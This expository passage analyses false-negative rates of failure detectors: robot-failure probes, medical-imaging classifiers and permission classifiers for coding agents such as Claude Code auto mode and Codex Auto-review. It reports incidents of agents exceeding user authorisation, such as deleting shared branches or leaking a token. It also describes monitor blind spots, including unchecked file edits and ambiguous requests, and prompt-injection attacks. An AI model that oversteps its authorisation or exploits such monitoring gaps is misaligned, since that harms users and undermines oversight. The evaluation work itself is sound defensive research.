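Another method estimates the probability of a rare event in steps. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power. To measure length, a program sends the model random prompts and keeps, for example, the tenth with the longest answers. It then makes small changes to those prompts to get a new set whose answers are all at least as long as the shortest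 one kept. It repeats these steps until some answers reach the length of interest. If this takes three rounds and a fifth of the last set qualifies, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The method needed as few as 200 answers and worked on models whose internals the researchers could not see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This method works only if outcomes vary in how bad they are. Uesato and colleagues rejected it for the humanoid because each episode either ended in a fall or did not, so the program had no near misses to keep.

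The random prompts come from a mathematical procedure that turns random numbers into strings of tokens, and the estimated probabilities changed substantially with its settings. Eshra and colleagues describe these probabilities as reference values for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. They contrast their method with one from OpenAI that simulates real conversations. The OpenAI method gives more realistic rates but becomes imprecise when the behaviour is very rare.

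## Robot manipulation: false negatives on rare kinds of failure

Redwood's filter caught more than 99.9 percent of the injuries in its test but still let through an obvious death. A false-negative rate is an average over every kind of failure in the test set, so it can be low even if the classifier misses nearly every failure of one rare kind. Robots that handle objects are a good example because they fail in many ways and researchers have begun to label failures by kind.

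### A probe that predicts robot failures

Many of these robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", and outputs movements for the robot. Developers usually take a model trained on images and text and train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. A VLA can fail unexpectedly when the lighting, objects or task differ from those in the demonstrations.

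In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such failures while the robot was still working. Their classifier, VLA-TUG, is a probe, meaning it takes another network's internal activations as input.

1. Each time the VLA chooses its next few movements, the probe takes the activations of one of its layers. It averages them separately for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, which gives 6,144 numbers.
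2. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory from step to step, combines these numbers with those from earlier in the run.
3. One output gives a failure score between 0 and 1. Another gives a probability for each of ten kinds of failure, such as a failed grasp or acting on the wrong object.

The researchers used Gemini, a Google model, to identify the kind of failure in the video of each failed run and the moment when the mistake became apparent. They labelled every step up to that moment dangerous and left out the steps after it, so that the probe would learn what comes before a failure. On LIBERO-X, their largest benchmark, three other ways of labelling the steps did 24 to 50 percent worse on average. They also weighted the loss to balance dangerous and safe steps, so the probe's score is not a probability, and they do not treat it as one.

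### Limits on both kinds of error

In this paper, "calibrated" means that the threshold comes with guaranteed limits on its error rates, not that the probe's scores match how often failures occur. The developer sets a maximum false-positive rate and a minimum share of failures that the probe must catch by the moment of the mistake. A procedure called Learn-then-Test then tries 181 thresholds on held-out runs and keeps only those whose observed errors would be very unlikely if either limit were broken. With 90 percent confidence, every threshold it keeps meets both limits. If none qualifies, it returns none. The Neyman-Pearson rule guarantees a limit only on the more serious type of error.

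Podolinsky and colleagues ran 14 experiments on LIBERO-X, a set of simulated tasks. Each experiment had 92 to 120 held-out failures. The researchers did not use the "unseen" tasks to train the probe or choose its threshold. Some experiments held out single tasks, others new combinations of familiar elements, and others a whole skill, such as pushing a button.

| False-positive limit | Guaranteed share caught in time | Experiments with a threshold | Seen tasks: false positives / caught in time | Unseen tasks: false positives / caught in time |
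|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% / 58.1% | 15.5% / 37.0% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 15.2% / 68.2% | 24.5% / 50.6% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 31.1% / 84.5% | 59.2% / 77.6% |

On seen tasks, both limits held in every experiment that produced a threshold. On unseen tasks, the guarantee does not formally apply, and the false-positive limit held in 40 to 86 percent of those experiments. Two earlier methods met the same limits in at most 29 percent of experiments. The comparison is biased in favour of Learn-then-Test because its percentages leave out the experiments where it returned no threshold. The 14 experiments also include only ten different sets of unseen tasks.

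The researchers also derive a lower bound on precision, between 58 and 71 percent depending on the limits. The bound also depends on how often the robot fails, and it failed in 58 percent of the benchmark runs. If it failed once in 100 runs, the same formula would give a bound of 1.7 percent with the limits in the first row.

### What merging rare kinds hides

Some kinds of failure are rare in this data, even though failures overall are common. Of the 1,258 failures on LIBERO-X, 37 percent involved the wrong object, while 1.5 percent, about 19 failures, were failed presses of a button or knob. Podolinsky and colleagues tested whether the probe could name the kind of failure. They reported balanced accuracy, which here is the share of failures named correctly within each kind, averaged over the kinds. They repeatedly merged the two smallest kinds until every kind held at least 5 percent of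 the failures. This leaves seven classes on LIBERO-X, the smallest of which combines press failures, timeouts and "other" failures with about 59 failures to open or close something.

The probe predicted the correct class 34 to 36 percent of the time on seen tasks and 20 to 26 percent of the time on unseen tasks. Always guessing the most common class would be correct 14 percent of the time.

The researchers left out a smaller benchmark, LIBERO-10, because its smallest classes held only 6 to 16 failures even after merging. This was a sound choice. If the probe classifies 3 of 6 failures correctly, its true accuracy on that class could be anywhere from 12 to 88 percent. Balanced accuracy weights every class equally, so with seven classes, one more correct answer in a class of 6 would raise the overall score by 2.4 points. The merging rule uses only the label counts, so the researchers could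 not choose the grouping that made their probe look best.

However, with the classes merged, a reader can't tell how well the probe identifies press failures. It could misclassify all 19 and still get 78 percent in the merged class if it got everything else there right. The accuracies also don't give a false-negative rate for each kind of failure. When the researchers scored the probe at its first alarm, they left out the failures that raised no alarm. When they scored it at the true moment of failure, they did so whether or not it had raised an alarm.

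The paper could have printed the raw counts for each kind of failure next to the merged results. Others can still count the misses, because the activations and labels of 3,180 simulated runs are public and the probe trains in about 7 seconds. But even if the probe caught all 19 press failures, its true false-negative rate on press failures could be as high as 15 percent.

*FRAMES* (2026) describes a different robot monitor and reports which kinds of failure it missed. The monitor caught 48 of 50 failures, including every dropped object and every grasp of the wrong object. Both misses were failed grasps.

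### A false-negative rate for each kind

Suppose a test set contains 100 failures, and the classifier misses 6 of them.

| Kind of failure | Failures | Missed | False-negative rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 95 | 2 | 2.1% | 0.3% to 7.4% |
| Rare | 5 | 4 | 80% | 28% to 99.5% |
| All | 100 | 6 | 6% | 2.2% to 12.6% |

The exact interval uses the binomial distribution directly, avoiding the approximations that are inaccurate for small samples. Its lower end is 28 percent because, if that were the true miss rate on the rare kind of failure, 4 or more misses in 5 tries would happen 2.5 percent of the time.

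With only five failures of the rare kind, the developer cannot tell whether the classifier misses a third of them or nearly all of them in general. The developer can still conclude that it does worse on the rare kind, because the two intervals do not overlap. If the developer had merged these 5 failures with 15 of another kind, all of which the classifier caught, the miss rate for the merged class would be 20 percent.

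The 6 percent also depends on how common each kind of failure is. In a kitchen where the rare kind makes up half of all failures, the same classifier would miss 41 percent of failures overall.

A guarantee on the overall rate of missed failures does not prevent a probe from missing every failure of a rare kind. The loosest limits in the LIBERO-X experiments require the probe to catch 65 percent of failures in time. It could meet that target while missing every failure that involved a wrong destination, a bad placement, a door or drawer, or a button, since together these make up 28 percent of all failures.

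### Hidden stratification in medical images

Researchers in medical imaging established the effect and named it hidden stratification. A label such as "fracture" covers several kinds of case, and a classifier may do much worse on some of them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured this in a workshop paper, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, and Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) published a longer version under the same title.

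A classifier for hip fractures with a ROC area of 0.994 missed 1.9 percent of 643 fractures overall, but 8.9 percent of the 81 cervical fractures (those in the neck of the thigh bone) and 10 percent of the 38 that a radiologist described as subtle. Cervical fractures made up 13 percent of the cases but about 7 of the 12 misses.

The results were worse for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. A widely used chest X-ray classifier had an ROC area of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, and 80 percent of the positives in the test set had one, so the classifier had probably learned to recognise the drain. It did worst on untreated patients, whose lives are at risk. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* found the same weakness when it tested a classifier of this type on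 other patients.

Rarity is only one reason a classifier misses some kinds of failure. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, a classifier did much better on images showing metal hardware (ROC area 0.98) than on those showing degenerative joint disease (0.76), although hardware made up only 11 percent of the abnormal cases and joint disease 43 percent. The original labels marked only 60 percent of the joint disease cases as abnormal. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found more false negatives for architectural distortion, where the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, even after accounting for breast density, race and age.

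### Labelling the kinds of failure

A developer who labels the kind of each failure in the test set can compute the false-negative rate for each kind without relabelling the training data. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for this and describes evaluation on subsets as an important requirement for approval by the U.S. Food and Drug Administration. Labels also cost little when a model can supply them, and Podolinsky and colleagues paid about one cent per failed run.

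The method covers only the kinds that someone thought to list. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the chest-drain problem another way, when a radiologist looked through the classifier's errors and noticed that many of the missed patients had no drain. Such a pattern is hard to spot if the kind turns up only a few times. They also tried grouping the test images automatically by the network's internal features. On the chest X-rays, 17 percent of the images in the group with many errors had drains, compared with 84 percent in the group with few. On the bone and joint X-rays, the groups hardly differed. They considered only groups of more than 100 images, so the grouping would not have found a kind with five examples. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that training teaches networks to ignore differences that don't matter for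 the label, which may be the differences that separate the groups.

The other obstacle is collecting enough failures of a rare kind. Showing that the false-negative rate on one kind of failure is below 5 percent takes 59 held-out failures of that kind without a miss. If press failures are 1.5 percent of all failures, a developer who waits for them to occur would need to collect about 3,900 failures to get 59 of them.

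Finer labels can also improve the classifier itself. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* describes a classifier trained on fewer images, in which the detached edge of the lung was marked. Its ROC area was 0.877, compared with at most 0.778 for established classifiers trained without such marks, and chest tubes misled it much less. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a network trained with comprehensive labels. They reported an ROC area of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and no clinically significant drop in any subgroup they checked.

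### Training for the worst group

Instead of the average loss, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

training loss = max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

For a catastrophe classifier, the groups would be the safe cases and each kind of failure. Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with a small, difficult group. In Waterbirds, a network tells water birds from land birds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. In CelebA, it judges hair colour, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another.

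| Test accuracy on the worst group | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Worst-group training, standard settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Worst-group training, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, the method did not improve results on CelebA, because a large network fits nearly every training example and even the worst group's loss is close to zero. Class weights lose their effect for the same reason. Stopping training early helped here too, and so did strongly penalizing large parameters on the two image tasks. The early-stopped networks had an average accuracy 1 to 4 points lower than networks trained the ordinary way.

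The model still generalised worst on the smallest group. On Waterbirds, its accuracy on that group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant. A group of 100 gets a term ten times as large as a group of 10,000. Training then gives the small group more weight, but the model still has no new examples to learn from.

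The method also needs a group label for every training example. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes techniques that reduce this burden, such as upweighting hard examples or retraining only the last layer, but says that they typically assume away the problem of missing group information. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) estimates the groups by clustering the network's features, which works only if the network already separates the groups. As with focal loss, wrong labels are a risk, because the worst group may be the one with the most labelling errors.

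### Sharing strength between related kinds

A classifier can learn to recognize a rare kind of failure partly from examples of similar kinds. When Podolinsky and colleagues trained one network to predict both the failure score and the kind of failure, it identified the kind correctly 3 to 4 points more often than a network trained only on the kinds, probably because general signs of trouble helped it recognize each kind. However, removing the output for kinds made no consistent difference to how many failures the probe caught.

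The same idea can make the estimated false-negative rate for the rare kind in the table above more stable. A developer could add 20 imaginary failures, with 6 percent of them missed to match the overall rate. The estimate then becomes (4 + 1.2) / (5 + 20), or 21 percent, instead of 80. That is a better guess if the rare kind resembles the others, but otherwise it hides most of the danger, and five examples are too few to tell which is true.

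### One detector per kind

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that has separate detectors for two kinds of failure. One detects erratic behaviour by measuring how much the robot's planned actions change from moment to moment. The other uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress on the task. A robot that consistently does the wrong thing would pass the first check, but the second could catch it. The paper acknowledges that the two kinds may not cover every failure.

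More detectors also mean more false alarms. Ten independent detectors that each flag 5 percent of safe runs would together flag 40 percent of them. To keep the total at 5 percent, each could flag only about 0.5 percent, so each would miss more failures.

A detector that learns to recognize a kind of failure from examples has fewer to learn from when that kind is rare. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) trained monitors for a physical robot on at most 11 failures of a stove task and 14 of a cup task. The best monitor had an area under the ROC curve of 0.84, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 1.00, so it could be perfect or not much better than guessing.

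### Flagging what looks unfamiliar

A classifier could also raise an alarm for anything unlike its training data, as the humanoid's failure predictor did for unfamiliar poses, which requires no examples of the rare failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* notes that such methods find obvious outliers but struggle to detect subtle changes in how an image was taken. These changes can worsen a classifier's performance without triggering the alarm.

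Distance in a network's feature space can also become uninformative on new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues tested detectors that measure whether a step lies closer to failed or successful training steps. One of these detectors scored 71 on familiar skills and 16 on new ones, measured by the area under the early-detection curve, where guessing scores about 20. VLA-TUG scored 68 and 39.

A rare failure may not look unusual. An X-ray of a collapsed lung looks more ordinary without a drainage tube in the chest than with one, so a novelty alarm would be more likely to flag the patient who is already being treated.

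## Permission classifiers for coding agents: error rates in use

Programmers now rely on danger classifiers. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, edits a programmer's files and runs shell commands, typed instructions that can delete data, publish code or change a company's servers. By default it asked users for permission first, and they approved 93 percent of the requests. Its auto mode lets a classifier decide instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains the design and reports error rates.

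The company keeps a log of incidents in which its agents did harm or nearly did. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) on a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a production database. Each was trying to help but went beyond what the user wanted. A dangerous action here is usually one the user did not authorise, so the same command can be safe in one session and dangerous in another.

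### Which actions the classifier checks

Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three groups:

- Actions that only read, such as opening or searching files, run without a check. So do actions that match a user's own "always allow" rules, except that auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit any code, such as one that allows every Python command.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because programmers can review them later with version control, the software that records changes to code.
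- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose prompt contains more than twenty rules for what to block, a few exceptions, and instructions for working out what the user has authorised. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

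The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Including both made the classifier worse on Anthropic's test of dangerous actions. The classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions when Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

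Each check has up to two stages. In the first, the model is told to err on the side of blocking and answers only yes or no. If it flags the action, the same model gets the same input again and is told to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs on only a few.

Because the classifier is a prompted language model, its ability to recognize dangerous commands comes from its general training. Anthropic uses its few recorded failures to tune and test the prompt, not to train a classifier from scratch, so the problems of resampling and loss weights do not arise. The prompt's instruction to err on the side of blocking takes the place of a low numerical threshold.

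### Error rates from 52 dangerous actions

Anthropic tested the classifier on real calls from its own employees, on real dangerous actions, and on synthetic attempts to leak data:

| | False positives, 10,000 real calls | False negatives, 52 real dangerous actions | False negatives, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

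The reasoning stage removes about 95 percent of the first stage's false alarms. It also lets through about 11 percent of the real dangerous actions that the first stage had caught, and 4 percent of the leaks.

The 17 percent figure corresponds to 9 misses in 52 cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent. The first stage's 6.6 percent does not correspond to a whole number of cases, since 3 misses would be 5.8 percent and 4 would be 7.7 percent. Averaging several runs could produce such a figure, but Anthropic does not explain it. Even with no misses, 52 cases would have supported only a claim that the false-negative rate is below 5.6 percent.

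The true rate may also be higher than the measured one. Anthropic tuned the first stage on its set of real dangerous actions, apparently the same 52, and chose the classifier's inputs partly based on its results on them. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangers that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the agent would force-push, overwriting the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Adding more examples of dangerous commands would probably not help much either, because the classifier already detects that the commands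 are dangerous.

### False alarms and misses in a million calls

Anthropic does not report the base rate. With a false-negative rate of 17 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, a million checked calls would give these results at two assumed base rates:

| Base rate | Dangerous calls | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1.7 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

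Because the 17 percent figure is uncertain, the number of misses could range from about 90 to 300 at the higher base rate and from about 1 to 3 at the lower one.

The reasoning stage is also more worthwhile when the base rate of dangerous calls is lower. In a million calls, it prevents about 81,000 false alarms. If 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous, it adds 104 misses, or one for every 780 false alarms it prevents. If 1 in 100,000 is dangerous, it adds about one miss, or one for every 78,000 false alarms it prevents.

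Low precision does less harm here than in most alarm systems, because a single false alarm doesn't interrupt the user. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task, much as Redwood's language model could write another sentence after a rejection. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user to step in. At a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, an agent that only attempted safe actions would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 checked calls.

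### How human reviewers did on the same commands

Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was an improvement for people who had turned off permission requests, but arguably a step back for those who checked every action carefully. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for several of its plans, citing a study of how carefully people check. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the study, which Anthropic ran and paid for. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

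| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the commands. The classifier stopped 89 percent, a false-negative rate of 11 percent. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have missed 110, which is 6 fewer than the classifier missed alone. The testers stopped about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

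The gap is too large to attribute to chance, but the testers may not represent developers at work. They had no code or servers of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful. However, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests in practice, which suggests that many of them also approve out of habit. The study measured responses only to dangerous commands, so it does not compare how many safe ones the testers and the classifier would have blocked. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it planted. If many testers saw the same one, the study provides much less evidence about the classifier than about people.

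Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

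At Gusto, a software company, the classifier blocked at least one call in about 10 percent of sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could explain it. At a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 safe calls has a 10 percent chance of at least one block.

Auto mode was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so many people now use the classifier without having chosen it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

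### A test with ambiguous requests

Researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested auto mode on harder cases in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: cancelling computing jobs, deleting stored files, deleting branches and restarting services. The requests were legitimate, but many left it unclear what the agent should change. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a colleague has a job with a similar name. For each request, a fixed rule specified which items the agent was allowed to change.

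The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a simulated environment, attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were dangerous.

| Task | Dangerous actions blocked | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 15 of 32 (47%) | 6 of 57 (11%) |
| Deleting stored files | 6 of 84 (7%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Deleting branches | 5 of 22 (23%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Restarting services | 1 of 4 (25%) | 13 of 40 (33%) |
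| All | 27 of 142 (19%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

Auto mode let through 81 percent of the dangerous actions (95 percent interval 74 to 87 percent). It blocked safe actions about as often as dangerous ones, so its Peirce score was very close to zero. It clearly distinguished dangerous actions from safe ones only on the job-cancelling task.

Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files in the project folder, which never reach the classifier. Of these, 51 were dangerous, and all went through. Nearly all came from the task of deleting stored files. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it edited the file where the simulation listed its stored objects. Some real projects also keep files that control live systems, so the gap exists outside the simulation. But the number of such edits depends on how the researchers built the simulation, so it is weak evidence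 of how common they are in practice.

Among the 160 actions it checked, the classifier missed 64 of the 91 dangerous ones (70 percent) and blocked 32 percent of the safe ones. It was more likely to flag commands that affected many items than commands that deleted one wrong item, though this was partly due to the mix of tasks. Ji and colleagues suggest that it responds to the scale of an action and doesn't verify that the user authorised each target. It often couldn't verify this because it wasn't given the tool outputs that would show who owns a job.

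The classifier was stricter but no more accurate when requests involved production systems than when similar requests involved low-risk systems. Its overall false-negative rate fell from 88 percent on low-risk systems to 75 percent on production systems, while its false-positive rate rose from 9 to 35 percent.

A language model, Claude Opus, labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the false-negative rate only to 79.6 percent, but at the same rate of disagreement, about 24 of the 203 unchecked labels would also be disputed. Auto mode still improved the final results slightly. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 38 when nothing was blocked.

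### Why the tests give 11, 17 and 81 percent

All three figures are false-negative rates for auto mode, but each describes a different set of dangerous actions.

| False-negative rate | Dangerous cases | How they entered the test |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1,053 planted commands | Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous |
| 17% | 52 real actions | An employee refused them or someone flagged them later |
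| 81% | 142 actions in simulated tasks | Researchers placed allowed and forbidden targets side by side |

The same classifier can have different miss rates depending on how it is tested. Suppose it misses 5 percent of obvious dangers and 70 percent of ambiguous ones. Its overall miss rate is 11.5 percent if a tenth of the test cases are ambiguous, 18 percent if a fifth are, and 70 percent if all are. If 36 percent of the dangerous actions in that last case also bypass the classifier, as the file edits did, the rate rises to 81 percent.

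The classifier also changed between the tests. The independent test dates from April, and by August Anthropic had added explicit rules about sharing data and given the classifier more information, such as whether a destination for code is public. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had tested it on synthetic attacks designed to expose weaknesses, and Anthropic used the results to improve it. The false-negative rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught.

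Ji and colleagues emphasise that their figure does not contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because they ran a stress test and did not sample ordinary use. Nobody has published how often real dangerous actions are ambiguous, so none of the three figures gives the miss rate for ordinary use. A team that gives vague instructions on servers it shares with others should expect more misses than Anthropic found in its tests.

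### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a model that approves actions, but the model reviews fewer of them. Codex works inside a sandbox, which restricts the files it can change and normally blocks its network access. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex documentation, explains that the model reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, it receives relevant tool outputs and can look up missing information itself.

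*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions within OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that users had themselves approved, so its false-positive rate is about 0.9 percent if all of those requests were safe. OpenAI used partly synthetic tests for dangerous actions, because its own traffic contains too few of them. The reviewer stopped 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, a false-negative rate of 9.7 percent. It stopped 99.3 percent of attacks that used planted instructions to run code or send data out. The rate fell to 90.2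 percent when the researchers included other kinds of attack, such as destructive deletions, mostly because the reviewer rated the additional cases as not serious enough to block, and the researchers often agreed with those ratings.

The sandbox improves precision by raising the base rate among the actions under review. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous and all dangerous actions need to leave the sandbox. A million actions would produce 72,000 requests, including all 100 dangerous ones. The reviewer would catch about 90 and raise about 650 false alarms, a precision of 12 percent. Without the sandbox, the same error rates would produce about 9,000 false alarms and a precision of 1 percent. The calculation does not hold if an agent can do serious damage inside the sandbox, for example by deleting a user's only copy of their work, because those actions never reach the reviewer.

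Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products directly, using 72 scenarios with planted instructions and ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is weak evidence about the classifiers, because only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against the Claude models even with no permission checks. Without restrictions, 19 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so the sandbox and reviewer together prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

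### Approvers that see what a command does

The text of a command may not reveal what it will do. For example, `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but the project's Makefile determines which files it deletes, and these could include the source code.

In *"Shall We Approve?"*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present Caper, which runs each command in an isolated container before deciding whether to allow it. Caper records which files the command changes, what it prints and whether it tries to use the network. A language model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

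The researchers compared Caper with other approvers on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 programming tasks in which the obvious approach can cause harm. YoloFS-Ext, which they built, has 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. All approvers in the table worked with the same agent, GLM-5.3-Flash.

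| Approver | SABER tasks that ended in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm | Harmful commands blocked, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – | – |
| Rule-based checker | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 18.6% | 62.7% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0% | 0% |
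| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The approvers that judged only text blocked the safe twins about as often as the dangerous commands, so making them stricter would not have helped. When Caper's approver had no effects report, harm on YoloFS-Ext rose to 17.6 percent and the approver blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins. When the same model had to predict the effects from the code, harm fell to 3.9 percent, but the approver still blocked 61.8 percent. With the observed effects, it blocked 1.0 percent of the twins.

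The twins show why text is not enough, but YoloFS-Ext makes every danger invisible in the command, which favours Caper. SABER is a fairer comparison. The 95 percent intervals for its harm rates were 5.0 to 9.1 percent for Caper and 12.2 to 18.0 percent for auto mode. Auto mode's interval overlaps with that of the agent without any approver (16.6 to 23.1 percent). The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as its classifier, so the version Anthropic ships may perform differently. They also corrected false positives in SABER's scoring. The original scoring gave harm rates of 9.0 percent for Caper and 16.0 percent for auto mode.

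The agent completed fewer SABER tasks safely with Caper (48.6 percent) than without an approver (57.4 percent), although with Caper more tasks ended without harm because the agent stopped or asked first. Rolling back a container can't undo an email or a change on another company's server. Wu and colleagues therefore disable network access during the trial run, so the approver sees only that a command tried to connect, not what it would have done. They note that a tool could also behave differently when it runs again.

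### False alarms across many rules

Some approvers check each action against a list of rules, such as "permanently deletes data" or "reads credentials". False alarms add up across rules, as they do across several robot-failure detectors. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, measured this for 24 models, most of them decision models, which return a probability for each question without generating text. All the test cases were synthetic, and Beno works for Agent Approve, which was preparing to release a product of this kind.

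GPT-6 wrote and labelled 2,643 actions, and Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled them without seeing the first labels. Beno set aside 1,108 for testing. These had 1,610 positive labels across 23 rules for blocking an action or asking the user, since one action can trigger several rules. Each model received a one-sentence definition of every rule, either alone or with examples and counterexamples. An action counted as triggering a rule if the model gave that rule a probability of at least 0.5.

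For Jev 1.14, the model that Beno chose for the product, the results were:

| | Definitions only | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, over all rules | 89.3% | 98.2% |
| False-positive rate, over all rules | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Harmless actions that triggered at least one rule | 77 of 252 (30.6%) | 12 of 252 (4.8%) |
| Dangerous actions that triggered none of the right rules | 3.1% | 1.3% |

If the 23 rules misfired independently, a false-positive rate of 2.5 percent per rule would interrupt 44 percent of harmless actions. The actual share was lower, probably because several rules tend to misfire on the same action. It was still about twelve times the per-rule rate, so developers who report only the per-rule rate would badly understate how often users get interrupted. The share of dangerous actions missed was lower than the share of labels missed, because an action that breaks several rules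 has several chances of being caught.

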